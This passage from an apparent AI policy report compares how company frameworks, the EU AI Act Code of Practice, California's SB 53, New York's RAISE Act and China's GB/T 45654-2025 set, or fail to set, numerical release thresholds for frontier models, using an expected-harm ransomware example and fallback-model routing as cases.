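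Anthropic's hacking evaluations do have some policy behind them. But a tier, like any capability threshold, limits a release only if the company also commits to a level of protection and to withholding the model until that protection is in place. Anthropic built strong hacking safeguards for Fable 5 without a published threshold requiring them. It could also stop building such safeguards for later models without having to explain why it had ignored a threshold.

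To make the thresholds comparable, the paper proposes translating them into expected harm. For each way of attacking, the calculation is:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

An attack often needs several steps to work, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step. Suppose that criminals make 10,000 ransomware attempts a year. Half get into a network, a fifth of those reach important files, and a tenth of those encrypt them, so 1% of attempts succeed. If each success costs $1 million, the total is $100 million a year. If a new AI model then raises the number of attempts to 12,000 and the chance of completing the last step from 10% to 15%, the success rate rises to 1.5% and the total to $180 million. The model therefore adds $80 million a year.

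The next step is to multiply the added harm by a factor for how people access the model. The factor is 1 for a public API. It would be lower for access limited to trusted customers, and it can be higher for downloadable weights, because people can copy the model and remove its safeguards. With a factor of 0.1 for trusted customers, the added harm in the example falls to $8 million. A product with several routes would need finer access categories, since a public API can give the same user a well-protected primary model and a poorly protected fallback.

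The method is useful mainly because companies that use it must state their assumptions. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion a year in global damage, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The factors for different kinds of access are guesses. The researchers found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons. For automated AI research, they abandoned expected harm and instead suggested a threshold based on how much faster AI is improving.

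### What the law requires in December 2026

| Law or standard | Status | Applies to | Numerical safety limit | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | In force, but signing the Code is voluntary | General-purpose models with "systemic risk" | No | The developer, under its own criteria; the European Commission can order restrictions or a withdrawal |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | In effect since November 2025, as a recommended standard | Generative AI services for the public | Yes | The authorities, by not registering the service |
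| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models, with more duties for large ones | No | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | No | The developer |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and then follow it. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, according to Secure Privacy's *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained* (2026).

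A company can meet the duty to report by publishing on the day of release, whatever the results, because the law leaves the release gate to the developer. The law does make that gate harder to ignore, since breaking a published framework can bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation. But the risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to be vague, because the state's attorney general can more easily check a promise to keep the attack success rate below 1% on every route than a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for the stricter duties, the maximum fine per violation is 0.2% of revenue.

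The law also explains why developers now publish two frameworks. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is its official framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the EU. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its internal practice. Anthropic likewise treats its compliance framework as the legal document and the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. It therefore dropped its promise to pause from a document that California doesn't treat as its framework. Anthropic argued correctly that the law would stop companies from abandoning their commitments quietly, but a company can still weaken its legal framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

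SB 53 would rarely apply to routing problems. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifiers in August 2026, it changed which model answered most flagged biology questions without changing either model. This probably does not count as substantially modifying a model. A business that builds a help desk from other companies' models has no duties under the law, even though it chooses the fallback model and may drop the system prompt.

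New York came closer to a legal gate. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped this ban. Like California's, it requires published frameworks and incident reports, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The ban had no numeric threshold either, so a court would have had to decide what was unreasonable, but it would have let the state challenge a release on safety grounds.

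### Europe leaves the limit to the developer

The EU's rules apply to general-purpose models that could cause harm on a very large scale. Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to be one of these. Developers must assess and reduce the risks, and can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice and following its safety chapter.

That chapter comes closest to a release gate among these Western texts. METR (2025) turns it into a template companies can adapt. The developer examines four main risks: hacking, loss of control over an AI system, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It defines tiers of risk and decides whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. If not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Under the Code, the developer goes ahead only once it has judged the risks acceptable.

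But the developer also sets the criteria for acceptable risk. One company could require that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks succeed and another that fewer than 1 in 20 do, and both could say they followed the Code. Developers must explain their reasoning to the EU's AI Office, which can question it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to fine developers and order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

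The Code deals with changes after release better than SB 53 does. Developers must update their report on a model when its abilities change materially, for example through new tools, or when they build it into systems in a materially different way. Moving an older model into a fallback role for millions of users could require such an update. These duties would normally not cover a small backup model trained with less computing power, even though it may be the weakest route in the product.

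### China tests the whole service

China's standard starts from the service that people use, so every model that answers is in principle part of what the provider has to assess. GB/T 45654-2025 also contains actual pass marks. The provider builds three sets of questions and draws a random sample from each:

| Set of questions | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
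| Questions the service should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Harmless questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The third row is a limit on over-refusal, which Western rules lack.

The first row shows how an average can hide a bad fallback. Suppose a fallback answers 50 of the 1,000 sampled questions, all unacceptably, and the primary model makes no mistakes. The service still scores 95% and passes comfortably. A provider that tests only when traffic is low and the primary model never fails might not test the fallback at all. Applying the same pass marks to each route separately would be much stricter.

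The standard also covers different dangers from the Western policies. Its list includes content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, and breaches of privacy or commercial secrecy. A service can do well on these and still help a skilled attacker break into a network. China's example shows that a government can set fixed pass marks for release, but not that these marks make a product safe.

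A provider must repeat its assessment after an important update to the model. The technical document that preceded the standard, TC260-003 of 2024, also required any service built on another company's model to use one registered with the authorities. Under such a rule, a Chinese help desk couldn't legally let its gateway switch to an unregistered foreign model during an outage. This would be a rare regulation that applies directly to the model behind a service, including any fallback.

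### Should governments set binding limits?

Anthropic, which gave up its own promise to pause, proposed in June 2026 that frontier developers should have to test their models, publish summaries of the results and submit to independent evaluation. It also wants governments to be able to block dangerous deployments, including Anthropic's own, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. This follows from the company's own reasoning, because if the problem with a pause is that competitors won't join in, a rule that binds all of them solves it. Williams and Freund had made this argument a few months earlier, when they criticised Anthropic for doing too little to promote regulation.

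Anthropic also has a commercial interest. It already pays for heavy safeguards, so a rule that made everyone else pay for them would help it compete. That is a reason to examine the details of its proposal, but not a good reason to reject it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, written by people who don't sell models, similarly concludes that when companies choose their own triggers, the one with the weakest trigger puts pressure on the rest to weaken theirs, and that a common minimum reduces this pressure.

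The main argument against fixed limits is that nobody can measure the risks well enough. The Frontier Model Forum writes that it is difficult to set and evaluate thresholds for advanced cyber risks. Anthropic shares this view and opposes laws that lock in particular technical methods. Its own policy now requires a "strong argument" instead of lists of controls. Its experience gives this view some support. Its first policy required it to evaluate models every three months, and it found that teams were rushing to meet the deadline instead of improving the tests. It later extended the interval to six months.

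Still, the objection is much stronger for some harms than for others. Testers can't measure the chance that a model will help cause a pandemic, but they can run the ransomware test described earlier. A government could set a numerical limit for harms like ransomware and, for harms like a pandemic, ask for an argument that others can challenge. Anthropic's June proposal would let an agency act on test results, and the company also wants safeguards against "overbroad discretion". A published numerical limit would help provide them.

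The second objection is cost, which Anthropic raises on behalf of smaller firms. When it endorsed SB 53, it approved of the bill's exemption for them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply the new duties only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only if the developer has more than $500 million in AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. These limits spare start-ups the cost, but they also leave out most businesses that build products from several suppliers' models, and those businesses often control the switch to a fallback. A cheaper duty might suit them better, such as keeping a list of routes and showing that each has passed a short test.

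A binding limit can also create false assurance. Customers may take a legal pass mark for proof of safety, though Kaur's calculations show that a few hundred clean tests prove little about rare failures. Published frameworks can create the same false assurance with less evidence behind them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) makes this complaint about SB 53 in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), warning that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments and would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

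Anthropic was more positive about the same law because it makes companies publicly accountable for their commitments and protects employees who report violations. Both descriptions are accurate. An employee who knew that a company had never tested the backup model it uses during outages could report it, but the company would have broken a commitment only if it had promised to test every route.

Governments can already act without any of these rules, as the US government did with its export controls on Fable 5. With a published limit and an agreed test, Anthropic would have had a standard to meet, and the government could have cited it. It would also have been harder for either side to change its standard after seeing the result.
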